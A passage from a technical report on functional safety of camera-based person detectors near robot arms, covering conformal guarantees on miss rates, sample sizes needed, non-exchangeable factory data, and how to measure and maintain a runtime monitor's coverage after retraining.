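Adding posture to the operating conditions would not solve the problem, because a monitor can check a worker's posture only after something has detected the worker. A drone can measure its height without detecting anyone in the image.

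Better camera diagnostics may therefore make little difference to the total risk. The example camera channel with a DC of 90% had 2 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures per hour. The example detector that missed 1% of people throughout their approach caused one dangerous miss every ten hours, 500,000 times the camera's rate. Raising the camera's DC to 99% would leave the combined rate almost unchanged.

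## Conformal guarantees on the miss rate

Conformal methods can limit how often the detector will miss someone, which none of the monitors described so far can do. Engineers use labelled examples to choose a threshold, and a theorem then bounds the average miss rate for people who come later. The theorem holds for any detector and any number of examples, as long as the later people are exchangeable with the examples, a condition that often fails in factories.

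### From labelled examples to a threshold

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, puts a margin around a prediction. To find how far the edge of a box may be from the worker's true position, a designer measures the error on 99 labelled examples not used in training. If the 95th smallest error is 18 centimetres, the robot treats every worker as 18 centimetres closer than the box indicates. In general, for a target error rate α and n examples, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

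This works because the next worker's error, which brings the total to 100, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 if that worker is exchangeable with the others. The chance that it is among the 95 smallest is therefore 95%.

A margin around a predicted box doesn't help when the detector misses a person and produces no box. For misses, *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the error with a loss between 0 and 1. The loss for an image can be the fraction of people in it whom the detector misses, so finding three people out of four gives a loss of 0.25. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, so the loss should fall or stay the same.

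If R is the average loss over the n examples at a given threshold, the designer chooses the highest (least cautious) threshold for which

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Take 99 labelled encounters with one person each, a target of 5% and these invented results:

| Confidence threshold | People missed | Left side of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3% |

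The designer chooses 0.2. The added 1 counts the next person as missed, which is the worst case. If the rule holds, the average loss over all 100 encounters is at most 5%, and the new encounter is equally likely to be any of them.

The proof needs a loss that never rises as the threshold falls. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that this property keeps the chosen threshold stable when one more example is added to the set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

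Because the designer picks the highest permitted threshold, the miss rate is usually just under the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a network that lists the objects in COCO photographs, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the network missed 9.96% of the objects on average.

### What the average covers

The guarantee limits the expected loss on a new exchangeable sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this expectation is over both the new sample and the calibration data, so the limit holds on average across calibration sets and not necessarily for each one. A designer who happens to collect 99 easy encounters will choose too high a threshold, and the miss rate in that designer's factory can exceed the limit.

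In one experiment in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025), the average guarantee held, but the risk exceeded the target in 20.92% of individual trials. The percentage was higher in a test on COCO. An alternative method kept the risk under control but produced larger prediction sets, which for a person detector would mean more false detections.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes another such method, by Tong and colleagues, for a yes-or-no alarm. The method sets the threshold from the ranked scores of held-out examples of one class, and keeps the error on that class below a chosen level with high probability. The fire study controls the miss rate of one alarm for the whole image, which would suit a robot arm that stops whenever anyone is in the picture.

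The designer also has to decide what counts as a sample. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) give an image without any objects a loss of zero. Under that convention, if 900 of 1,000 calibration images show an empty hall, a detector that misses every person has an average loss of 10% and meets a target of 11%. The calibration set for a robot cell should therefore contain only encounters with people.

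Crowds have a similar effect. If a detector finds everyone in nine images of ten people each but misses a lone worker in a tenth image, the average loss per image is 10%, even though it missed only 1 person in 91. The per-image figure is probably closer to the hazard, because the tenth image contains nobody else whose detection would have stopped the arm.

### How many samples a low target needs

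If the detector misses nobody in the calibration data, R is zero and the left side of the rule is 1/(n + 1), so the rule cannot be satisfied for any target below that value. A target of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs at least 99,999 exchangeable samples.

| Target miss rate | Encounters needed with no miss | Encounters needed with one miss | Time to collect the no-miss set at ten encounters an hour |
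|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 199 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1,999 | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 199,999 | 14 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 1,999,999 | 11 years |

The times assume that the cell runs day and night. PL b would require the last row if ten people an hour approached the arm and every miss were dangerous. Someone would also have to label every encounter.

Finding no misses on a small validation set therefore supports a much weaker guarantee than it seems to. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes looking for a confidence threshold at which a detector misses no foreground pedestrian in the validation images, and leaves open how far detectors can meet this requirement. If a detector met it on 500 images, the conformal rule would support a target miss rate of 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

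### When there is no box to keep

The theorem also requires that, at the most cautious setting, the loss on every sample is no higher than the target. Person detectors violate this condition when no candidate box fits a worker, because the loss is then 1 at every threshold, including zero.

Based on Miller and colleagues' counts, this alone would have kept Faster R-CNN's miss rate on COCO at about 6.5% or higher. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) found that a large YOLOv8 detector missed 11 to 18% of the objects in road images, even when they kept every box that scored at least 0.001.

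The same difficulty arose with French railway signals. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) collected 3,414 images from videos filmed from drivers' cabs. They fixed the confidence threshold at 0.3 and enlarged the predicted boxes to cover enough of the true signals, with a target loss of 10%. For two of their three pretrained detectors, no margin was large enough, because too many images had no box to enlarge. They think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risk levels.

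Unlike a detector, a monitor can be set to raise an alarm on every image. Every miss then raises an alarm, so the rule always has a solution, although the solution may be a setting at which the arm never moves.

### Exchangeability in a factory

Samples are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. For a robot cell, the designer can check this by asking whether an expert could tell from the recordings that somebody had shuffled the dates. An expert usually could, which means the recordings are not exchangeable.

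Consecutive images are nearly identical. A target of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 samples, and a camera taking ten images a second records that many images in less than three hours. At ten encounters an hour, those images show only about 28 encounters. If each encounter counts as one sample, the lowest possible target is 1 in 29.

Encounters also involve the same people repeatedly. If twenty employees account for all the calibration encounters, the guarantee may hold for their next visit but not for a contractor's first. Conditions also change over time. The night shift works under lamps, people wear thick coats in winter, and everyone may switch to new workwear on the same day. If the detector responds differently to the new workwear, no earlier recording is exchangeable with the encounters after the switch.

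A deliberately difficult test set, like the one Kurzidem and colleagues built, is not exchangeable with everyday operation either. It tends to give an overly cautious threshold, which is safer but causes more false stops.

### Repairs and their price

Near-duplicate images are the easiest problem to fix. Andéol and colleagues left at least five seconds between their railway images to avoid repeating the same signal. In a robot cell, a worker may kneel beside the robot for a minute, so it is better to treat the whole encounter as one sample. The loss could be 1 if the detector misses the person for longer than the arm can tolerate, and 0 otherwise.

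Roboticists already calibrate on whole runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does so because the steps within a run are correlated, and it bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes the first unsafe state from each run, which gives an error guarantee for the whole run. Calibrating on whole runs reduces the sample size, so three hours of video yield only 28 samples.

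**Known shifts.** A designer who knows how the mix of scenes will change can correct for it by weighting the calibration losses. In the earlier example, crouching people account for 4 of 104 daily encounters in the normal week and 40 of 50 in the maintenance week. To calibrate for the maintenance week with normal-week data, the designer multiplies the loss of each encounter by its type's share in the maintenance week divided by its share in the normal week, which is 20.8 for crouching people and 0.208 for carried boxes.

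Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds for the new mix. But the worst possible loss for the next person rises from 1 to 20.8, which replaces the added 1 in the rule. With 1,040 calibration encounters, the lowest possible target rises from about 0.1% to 2%. The weights also have to be right, and they correct only for a change in how often each condition occurs, so they do not help if new overalls make crouching people harder to detect.

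**Unknown shifts.** For these, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much of the guarantee can be lost. Each calibration sample i gets a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here coverage means the probability that a prediction set contains the true value. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes if sample i and the new sample are swapped. It is 0 if the distribution stays the same and 1 if the distributions before and after the swap do not overlap. For independent samples, dᵢ is at most 2tᵢ − tᵢ², where tᵢ is the distance between the distributions of sample i and the new sample.

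If a change of lighting puts every old sample at a distance of 0.05 from the new conditions, dᵢ can be as high as 0.0975, and a target error rate of 1% becomes a bound of almost 11%. With a target of 1 in 100,000, even a distance of 0.001 would allow an error rate about 200 times the target. The bound can be tighter in practice, because Barber and colleagues show that it only needs to account for changes in the detector's errors. New paint on the walls does not loosen the bound if the detector makes the same errors as before.

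Giving old samples less weight reduces the damage from slow drift. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If each sample counts 1% less than the one after it, the weights add up to at most 99, and the error target cannot go below 1 in 100 however much data the designer collects.

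**Online adjustment.** Barber and colleagues also describe a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès, which compares the coverage achieved so far with the target and adjusts the settings accordingly. Somebody has to find out whether each prediction was right. An electricity company learns the true demand within hours, but a silent miss leaves no record, so the factory would have to keep labelling its recordings. The method also adjusts only after the detector has missed people.

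**Guarantees by group.** The designer calibrates each condition separately. Taylor and colleagues did this for weather, with a target miss rate of 20%. On a set of real traffic photographs, their detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog when it used one threshold for all weather conditions. With separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow, it missed 18.8 to 19.4% in each, while producing 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

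With a threshold set on clear-day images, the detector missed 28 to 36% of the objects in night images from another collection. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the miss rate back to the target, but produced many more false detections, at 43 to 117 per image. These are road scenes with many objects, but a robot arm that stopped for every false detection would hardly move.

Each group also needs enough samples. At four encounters with crouching people a day, collecting 99 takes 25 days and supports a target miss rate no stricter than 1 in 100. The controller must also identify which group applies. It can use a clock to identify the shift, but it cannot determine the posture of a worker it hasn't detected. Even weather was difficult for Taylor and colleagues to identify, as their camera-based estimators could not isolate fog.

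### Guarantees on box size

Many conformal studies of object detection limit errors in the position or size of boxes, which doesn't help when the detector misses a person and draws no box. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, corrected the height and width of boxes around signals. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, did similar work on the location of runways for aircraft landing systems.

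The larger railway study shows that a guarantee covering only the signals a detector has found can be misleading. One detector, after extra training on railway images, produced few boxes, but they were accurate. It therefore needed the smallest margins when the guarantee covered only the signals it had found, with boxes about 1.3 times as large in each direction. When missed signals counted too, it needed the largest margins, with boxes about 13 times as large in each direction.

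The 2025 method by Andéol and colleagues accounts for undetected objects by calibrating the confidence threshold first. It then calibrates a margin for the boxes and a set of possible labels for each. But the losses for the threshold step only count boxes, so two boxes around coat stands in an image of two workers would give a loss of zero. With a target of 2% on COCO, the transformer-based detector DETR had to keep 19 or 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss, although the images average about seven labelled objects.

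Taylor and colleagues accidentally tested this weakness when they reran the published code. The code puts YOLOv8's boxes in the wrong places when it processes images of different sizes together, which cut the detector's average precision from 45.1 to 10.7. In a trial with 600 images, the error barely affected the threshold step, which kept 11.5 boxes per image instead of 11.1. The margin step compensated by enlarging the boxes 4.7 times instead of 1.2 times. For their own weather tests, they used the loss a person detector needs, which counts an object as found only if a box matches it.

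The study with the setting closest to a robot cell also concerns position. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, use two camera views to predict where a person's joints will be during the time the robot needs to stop. They surround each predicted joint with a sphere and set the radii by split conformal prediction. The robot moves only if its path avoids all the spheres. The resulting volumes are 7.6 times smaller than those from the usual assumption that a person may move in any direction at full speed.

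They bound the rate of dangerous failures at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99.999% confidence, just inside the range for PL d, and describe this as necessary but not sufficient for that level. In their test distribution, the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound for a person who stayed the whole hour would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, too high even for PL b.

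More importantly, Thumm and colleagues assume that exactly one person is present throughout, and defer the case of people entering or leaving to future work. Their bound therefore does not cover failing to detect someone who walks in. They also expect exchangeability to fail in unfamiliar situations, so they added a novelty monitor that replaces suspicious poses with earlier predictions.

### Guarantees on a monitor's alarms

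A conformal limit applies to the share of all people whom the detector misses, while monitor coverage is the share of those misses that the monitor catches. In the example with 99 encounters, the detector missed 12 people at a threshold of 0.5 and 4 at 0.2. If the designer treats the extra low-scoring boxes as a monitor, it catches 8 of the 12 misses, or 67%. A better detector might miss 5 people at 0.5 and 4 at 0.2. It would meet the same 5% target, but the monitor would catch only 1 of the 5 misses, or 20%.

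Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, come much closer to monitor coverage. They tune warning systems so that no more than a fraction ε of unsafe situations pass without a warning. They calibrate only on unsafe examples and need about 1/ε of them. In tests on a driver warning system and a robot gripper, many setups gave false warnings in less than 1% of safe situations.

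For a person detector, the unsafe examples would be misses. Suppose a designer collects 99 misses and sets the alarm threshold at the lowest monitor score among them, so all 99 would have raised an alarm. If the next miss is exchangeable with these, it has at least a 99% chance of raising an alarm. This guarantee requires far fewer samples than demonstrating a low miss rate, although a detector that misses 1% of people needs about 9,900 encounters to produce 99 misses.

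The 99% is still an average over calibration sets. For a monitor with continuous scores and independent misses, the chance that its true coverage is below 99% is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. The 99% also depends on the mix of misses, so a maintenance week with many crouching people could invalidate it. And the theorem does not limit false alarms. If one of the 99 misses has the same monitor score as an empty hall, the threshold must be low enough that the empty hall triggers an alarm too.

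Luo and colleagues add that failures to warn may be correlated, since the guarantee applies to each situation separately. They consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. A machine builder who sells the same monitor to 500 factories is in a similar position to the fleet company. If the monitor overlooks people in a new style of workwear, it may overlook them in every factory that buys those clothes.

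## Measuring what fraction of misses a monitor catches

However engineers set a monitor's threshold, they then have to measure what fraction of the detector's misses the monitor catches at that threshold. The calculation is a single division, but published tests seldom report the necessary counts, and retraining the detector can change the result.

### The four counts

Suppose a designer records 1,000 encounters in the robot cell, each with one person, and compares the detector's output and the monitor's alarms with hand-made labels.

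| | Alarm in time | No alarm in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the person | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Detector finds the person | 48 | 912 | 960 |

Monitor coverage is the share of misses with a timely alarm, which is 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other encounters with an alarm, which is 48 of 960, or 5%. The table leaves out periods when the cell is empty. Alarms in those periods are also false, and the designer has to count them per hour because there are no encounters to divide by.

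Neither figure means much without the other. A monitor that raised an alarm in every encounter would have a coverage of 100%, and one that raised alarms at random in 5% of encounters would catch about 5% of the misses. A simple confidence monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues used for comparison came close to the first case, flagging 98% of the laser scans with a missed object but also 99% of the scans without one.

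*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that, in their simplest form, are fractions of all cases. In the example, the safety gain is 30 of 1,000 (3%), the residual hazard is 10 of 1,000 (1%) and the availability cost is 48 of 1,000 (4.8%). Monitor coverage is the safety gain divided by the safety gain plus the residual hazard, or 75% here. Of these figures, the residual hazard is closest to the risk a worker faces, because it depends on the detector as well as the monitor. If a better detector missed only 15 people and the monitor caught 6 of them, coverage would drop to 40% even though the number of people who go unnoticed would fall from 10 to 9.

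In research on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, "coverage" instead means the share of inputs that the monitor accepts. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses this meaning when it plots the risk of error against coverage. A coverage of 95% then means that the monitor rejected 5% of the inputs, regardless of how many errors were among them.

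### Equal AUROC, different coverage

Researchers usually report separation, or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), rather than coverage and the false-alarm rate at one threshold. The curve plots coverage against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. But a robot runs at one threshold, and two monitors with the same AUROC can behave very differently there.

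In a hypothetical comparison, monitor A gives 60% of the misses a higher score than any normal encounter, and the scores of the other 40% are spread evenly among those of the normal encounters. Monitor B's scores for all the misses are spread evenly among those of the highest-scoring 40% of normal encounters.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coverage at a 5% false-alarm rate | 62% | 13% |
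| False-alarm rate at 90% coverage | 75% | 36% |

Monitor A is far better for a factory that tolerates few false stops. Monitor B is better if the designer needs 90% coverage, though it would stop the arm in more than a third of normal encounters.

Yatbaz and colleagues tested two versions of their monitor, one using six successive laser scans and the other using eight. Both had an AUROC of 0.697. At the same threshold, the six-scan version caught 61% of the scans with a missed object and had a false-alarm rate of 33%, while the eight-scan version caught 48% and had a false-alarm rate of 23%.

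In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise the usual metrics for novelty detectors for taking little account of the threshold. They propose a metric that penalises poor separation between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

Some papers report the false-alarm rate at a fixed coverage, such as 95%. This is more useful, but researchers often use the test results to find the threshold that gives that coverage, as Yatbaz and colleagues did for their list of false-alarm rates. A manufacturer has to fix the threshold before the monitor goes into service, and coverage on new data may then differ from 95%.

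### People, images or encounters

The same recording can give very different coverage figures depending on whether the tester counts images or encounters. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, and the detector loses the person in ten encounters. In nine of them, the loss lasts half a second and the monitor raises no alarm. In the tenth, the detector misses a kneeling worker for 45.5 seconds and the monitor raises an alarm on every image. The monitor has then flagged 455 of the 500 images in which the detector missed a person, or 91%, but it has raised an alarm in only one of the ten encounters.

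Counting images can also make a monitor look worse than it is. If the monitor flags only the first image of every five-second miss and the arm then stays stopped, coverage is 2% by image and 100% by encounter.

If misses are counted by person, a single alarm on an image with three missed people counts as three catches, although the arm stops only once. Counting by image avoids this but hides partial success. In Nagao and Machida's picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog, neither detector gets all three objects right, so the pair scores zero by image. Counted by object, the pair scores two out of three, because at least one detector is right about each of two objects.

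For a robot cell, the encounter is usually the best unit because safety depends on whether the arm reaches a safe state in time for the person. It also takes the most work to measure, since the tester needs continuous recordings and a rule for how long a miss may last before it becomes dangerous.

Guerin and colleagues compared two ways of counting in a driving simulator, using a scenario where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in front of a car with a YOLOv5 detector. The car brakes when the detector places a pedestrian in a marked region ahead. A monitor also stops the car if image contrast drops too far or if detection boxes appear implausibly from one image to the next. They ran the scenario 53 times, with up to 220 images per run and faults such as smoke, sun flare and lost pixels.

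Measured per image, the monitor caught about 76% of the detector's errors, which included false detections as well as misses, and it flagged about 9% of the error-free images. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented only half of those collisions and reduced the car's availability by 80%. In this test, any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so even a modest false-alarm rate per image ended most runs early.

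### Converting published results

Some papers give enough information to calculate coverage, or at least a lower limit for it. For Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction, Zimmermann and colleagues report recall of 64.3% on all the test photographs and 84.5% on those the monitor accepted, which implies coverage of at least 67%. The share of people missed fell from 35.7% to 15.5%, but this relative reduction of 56.6% is not the monitor's coverage, because it compares two different sets of people.

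Let q be the share of all people who appear in accepted photographs. The detector's missed people in those photographs make up 0.155q of everyone in the test, while its misses overall make up 0.357. Then:

monitor coverage = 1 − 0.155q / 0.357

The paper does not give q, the fraction of people who are in accepted photographs. But the people found in accepted photographs, 0.845q of everyone in the test set, cannot outnumber the people found in all photographs, 0.643 of everyone. So q is at most 0.643 / 0.845, or 76%, and coverage is at least 67%. The test set contains 10,777 people, of whom the detector missed about 3,850. At most about 1,270 of those were in accepted photographs, so at least about 2,580 were in photographs the monitor flagged.

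| Share of people in accepted photographs | Monitor coverage |
|---|---|
| 76% (the maximum) | 67% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 40% | 83% |

Higher coverage in this table comes with more stops. In the bottom row, 60% of all people would be in photographs that stop the robot. For comparison, a monitor that rejected photographs at random until it had removed 24% of the people would catch about 24% of the misses.

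The 67% applies only to photographs from the same collection that Zimmermann and colleagues used to train the monitor. For the photographs taken in bad weather, where recall rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, the same calculation shows only that coverage is at least 22%. The true figure may be higher, but the published results do not establish it.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) is easier to convert because it uses the measures of Guerin and colleagues. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors for a small YOLOv5 detector that finds the runway during landing. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits. Another, following Torens and colleagues, checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The third checks whether the detector's internal features lie inside boxes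 that enclose the features from correct detections on the training data. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, by missing the runway, placing the box badly or reporting a runway elsewhere.

Dividing the safety gain by 0.202 gives the share of faulty images that each monitor flagged, and dividing the availability cost by 0.798 gives the share of good images it flagged.

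| Monitor | Faulty images flagged | Good images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flight limits | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Detector features | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The image-property monitor was hardly better than chance on these images. The three monitors together caught almost half of the faulty images, but they also rejected 39% of the good ones, and a random alarm at that rate would have caught 39% of the faulty ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system, but they emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since the combined gain is not far below the sum of the separate gains. That is weak evidence of quality, because random alarms also overlap very little.

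### How many misses a test needs

Yang and Wang's monitor caught 29 of 31 failures in a driving simulator, or 93.5%. With so few failures, this estimate is imprecise, and the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for the monitor's true coverage runs from roughly 79% to 99%. If true coverage were at the lower end, the monitor would have a 2.5% chance of catching 29 or more of 31 failures, and if it were at the upper end, the same chance of catching 29 or fewer. Under ISO 13849-1, the interval extends from "low" diagnostic coverage to the edge of "high".

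Yang and Wang calculated a confidence interval for false alarms but not for coverage. Their monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. The coverage estimate from Guerin and colleagues' simulations is much less certain because it is based on only about eight collisions. The monitor prevented about four of them, and 4 out of 8 gives a confidence interval of 16% to 84%.

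A designer usually wants to show that coverage is at least some value c. If the monitor catches all n misses in a test, and its true coverage is only c, the probability of this perfect result is cⁿ. To claim at least c with 95% confidence, the designer needs enough misses to push that probability below 5%:

cⁿ ≤ 0.05

For c = 0.9, the probability of catching every miss is 5.2% with 28 misses and 4.7% with 29, so the test needs 29 misses. If the monitor fails to catch one, the number needed rises by more than half.

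| Coverage to show | Misses needed if the monitor catches all | Misses needed if it fails once | Encounters needed for the first column if the detector misses 1% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 600 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 |

At ten encounters an hour, day and night, 600 encounters take two and a half days and 29,900 take about four months. Collecting the same number of misses takes longer with a better detector. If the detector misses one person in a thousand, collecting 299 misses would take more than three years.

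The last row also applies to the conformal threshold based on 99 misses. That threshold has a 37% chance of a true coverage below 99%, and the designer needs 299 misses to reduce that chance to less than 5%.

Safety engineers are familiar with tests of this kind. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, a 2022 paper on failure-free tests of components, describes statistical testing as a direct way to estimate a program's probability of failure on demand, with a confidence bound, and says that standards such as IEC 61508 recommend it. For a monitor, a "demand" is a miss by the detector, and testers cannot choose when misses occur.

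The calculation assumes independent misses. Missing the same kneeling worker in 300 images amounts to roughly one independent miss. Yatbaz and colleagues had 918 scans with a missed object, but these came from at most 150 traffic scenes of 20 seconds each, so an interval based on 918 independent misses would be much too narrow.

The designer must also fix the threshold before the test. Adjusting it until the monitor catches all 29 misses shows only that such a threshold exists. Trying many monitors also makes a perfect result weaker evidence. A monitor with a true coverage of 90% has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 out of 29. If a team tests twenty such monitors on separate sets of 29 misses, the chance that at least one gets a perfect result is about 62%.

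### Where the misses come from

A silent miss leaves no record. The right answer is also often unavailable while the system is running, which Ferreira and colleagues call the oracle problem. To find silent misses, engineers therefore have to record the sensor data, label them afterwards and repeat this periodically as conditions change.

Labelling 29,900 encounters by hand is expensive, and the obvious shortcuts distort the result. If engineers look for misses only among images the monitor flagged, they will find only misses it caught, and measured coverage will be 100%. If they use a second camera-based detector to find misses, they will overlook people both detectors miss, who are probably also the hardest for the monitor to catch. A laser scanner or a badge reader at the entrance gives a more independent count of who was in the cell. Someone should still check a random sample of recordings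 that appear empty.

Staged encounters are much faster. A test team can crouch, carry boxes and wear fire protection suits all day, and each person and posture adds a fairly independent case. The mix of conditions is artificial, so the results need weighting by condition, just as they do for a test set with extra rare events. Staging also covers only conditions that somebody has thought of.

Another shortcut is to raise the detector's confidence threshold until it misses more people. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, it would discard boxes that score 0.8. A monitor that flags boxes just below the threshold would catch nearly all of these misses, but it would not catch a worker for whom the detector produces no box at all.

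Engineers can inject faults into hardware, and researchers have tried to do the same with neural networks. Henriksson points out that corrupting a randomly chosen weight reveals little about a network's robustness, because a model can contain several million weights. Researchers more often alter the images, as Dario and colleagues did with their runway images. Their converted results show how strongly coverage depends on the kind of alteration. The first figure in each cell is the share of faulty images that the monitor flagged, and the second is the share of good images it flagged.

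| Runway images | Image-property monitor | Detector-feature monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Light defocus blur | 30% / 35% | 22% / 11% |
| Medium frosted blur | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy fog | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Heavy noise | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

A manufacturer who tested the image-property monitor only with heavy noise could report 100% coverage, but only because the monitor rejected every image. This monitor responds to an alteration in the image whether or not the alteration makes the detector fail. The detector-feature monitor, by contrast, flagged only 6% of the detector's failures in heavy noise, where the detector fails on 82% of the images.

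Simulation lets a tester replay exactly the same encounter with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues warn that simulators differ significantly from the real world, where unexpected conditions can arise. They also cite a study in which tests on recorded data did not reveal safety violations that appeared once the whole system ran in simulation. Recorded misses from the site are the best evidence for the final figure, while simulation and staged tests help find weaknesses earlier and at lower cost.

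### Coverage after retraining

Suppose a monitor catches all 299 misses that a designer has collected. Guerin and colleagues state that a result like this holds only for the detector and operating domain tested. Many developers retrain their networks regularly, and by that standard they can't keep the old coverage figure for the retrained detector, even if it has improved.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this is safe. They used a simulated car driven by a neural network directly from sensor data. The monitor was a conventional program that tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and braked in an emergency. The researchers kept the monitor the same throughout the study and saved the driving network at five stages of its training.

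Each of the five versions drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered every combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every crash with the same driving commands, but let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

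| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The last version drove better by itself, but with the monitor it crashed more often at every level of traffic. In normal traffic, training cut the number of crashes without the monitor to 58% of the earlier value, but the share that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 24% to 43%, a factor of 1.8, so the number of crashes with the monitor rose slightly. With twice as many vehicles, the last version caused 26% fewer crashes alone but 18% more with the monitor.

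Terrosi and colleagues think the network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help. The remaining crashes were more often of a kind the monitor could not prevent. An engineer who kept using the coverage measured with the second version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the last version, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

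The study shows that the effect exists, but Terrosi and colleagues do not expect the numbers to carry over to real vehicles. Even at its best, their car crashed every few kilometres. Coverage did not fall at every stage of training, and in normal traffic it rose slightly between the third and fourth versions. The monitor also checked for collisions, not missed people. But the mechanism requires only that a monitor handle some failures better than others, which is true of every monitor for person detectors.

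Retraining a detector on its monitor's alarms, a common way of improving detectors, may strengthen the effect. Yang and Wang recommend logging every situation in which the monitor raises an alarm and retraining the network on the recordings. Suppose a detector misses 100 people in a month and the monitor catches 80 of them. If retraining on those 80 prevents 60 such misses, the detector will miss 40 people a month, of whom the monitor will catch 20. Coverage will have fallen from 80% to 50%, but nobody is worse off, because 20 people still go unnoticed. The danger arises if retraining also creates new misses that the monitor cannot catch, or if somebody keeps using the 80% figure in calculations. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on a monitor's alarms would make the loss of coverage worse.

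They conclude that developers have to test the network and the monitor together after every change. For a person detector, recorded data can reduce the effort. The team has to count the new detector's misses on all 29,900 recorded encounters, not just the 299 that the old one missed, because the new detector may find most of those people and miss others whom the old one found. The recordings also have to stay out of the training data, or the new detector will do unusually well on them.

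### Causes that detector and monitor share

It is tempting to avoid joint tests by multiplying two separate results. If the detector misses 1.2% of people, and a monitor with its own way of finding people overlooks 2%, both should fail in about 1 encounter in 4,200. The multiplication is correct only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the detector has failed. A few difficult encounters can make it badly wrong, as these invented figures show:

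| Kind of encounter | Share of encounters | Detector misses the person | Monitor overlooks the person | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.002% |
| Brown coat against a brown pallet | 2% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

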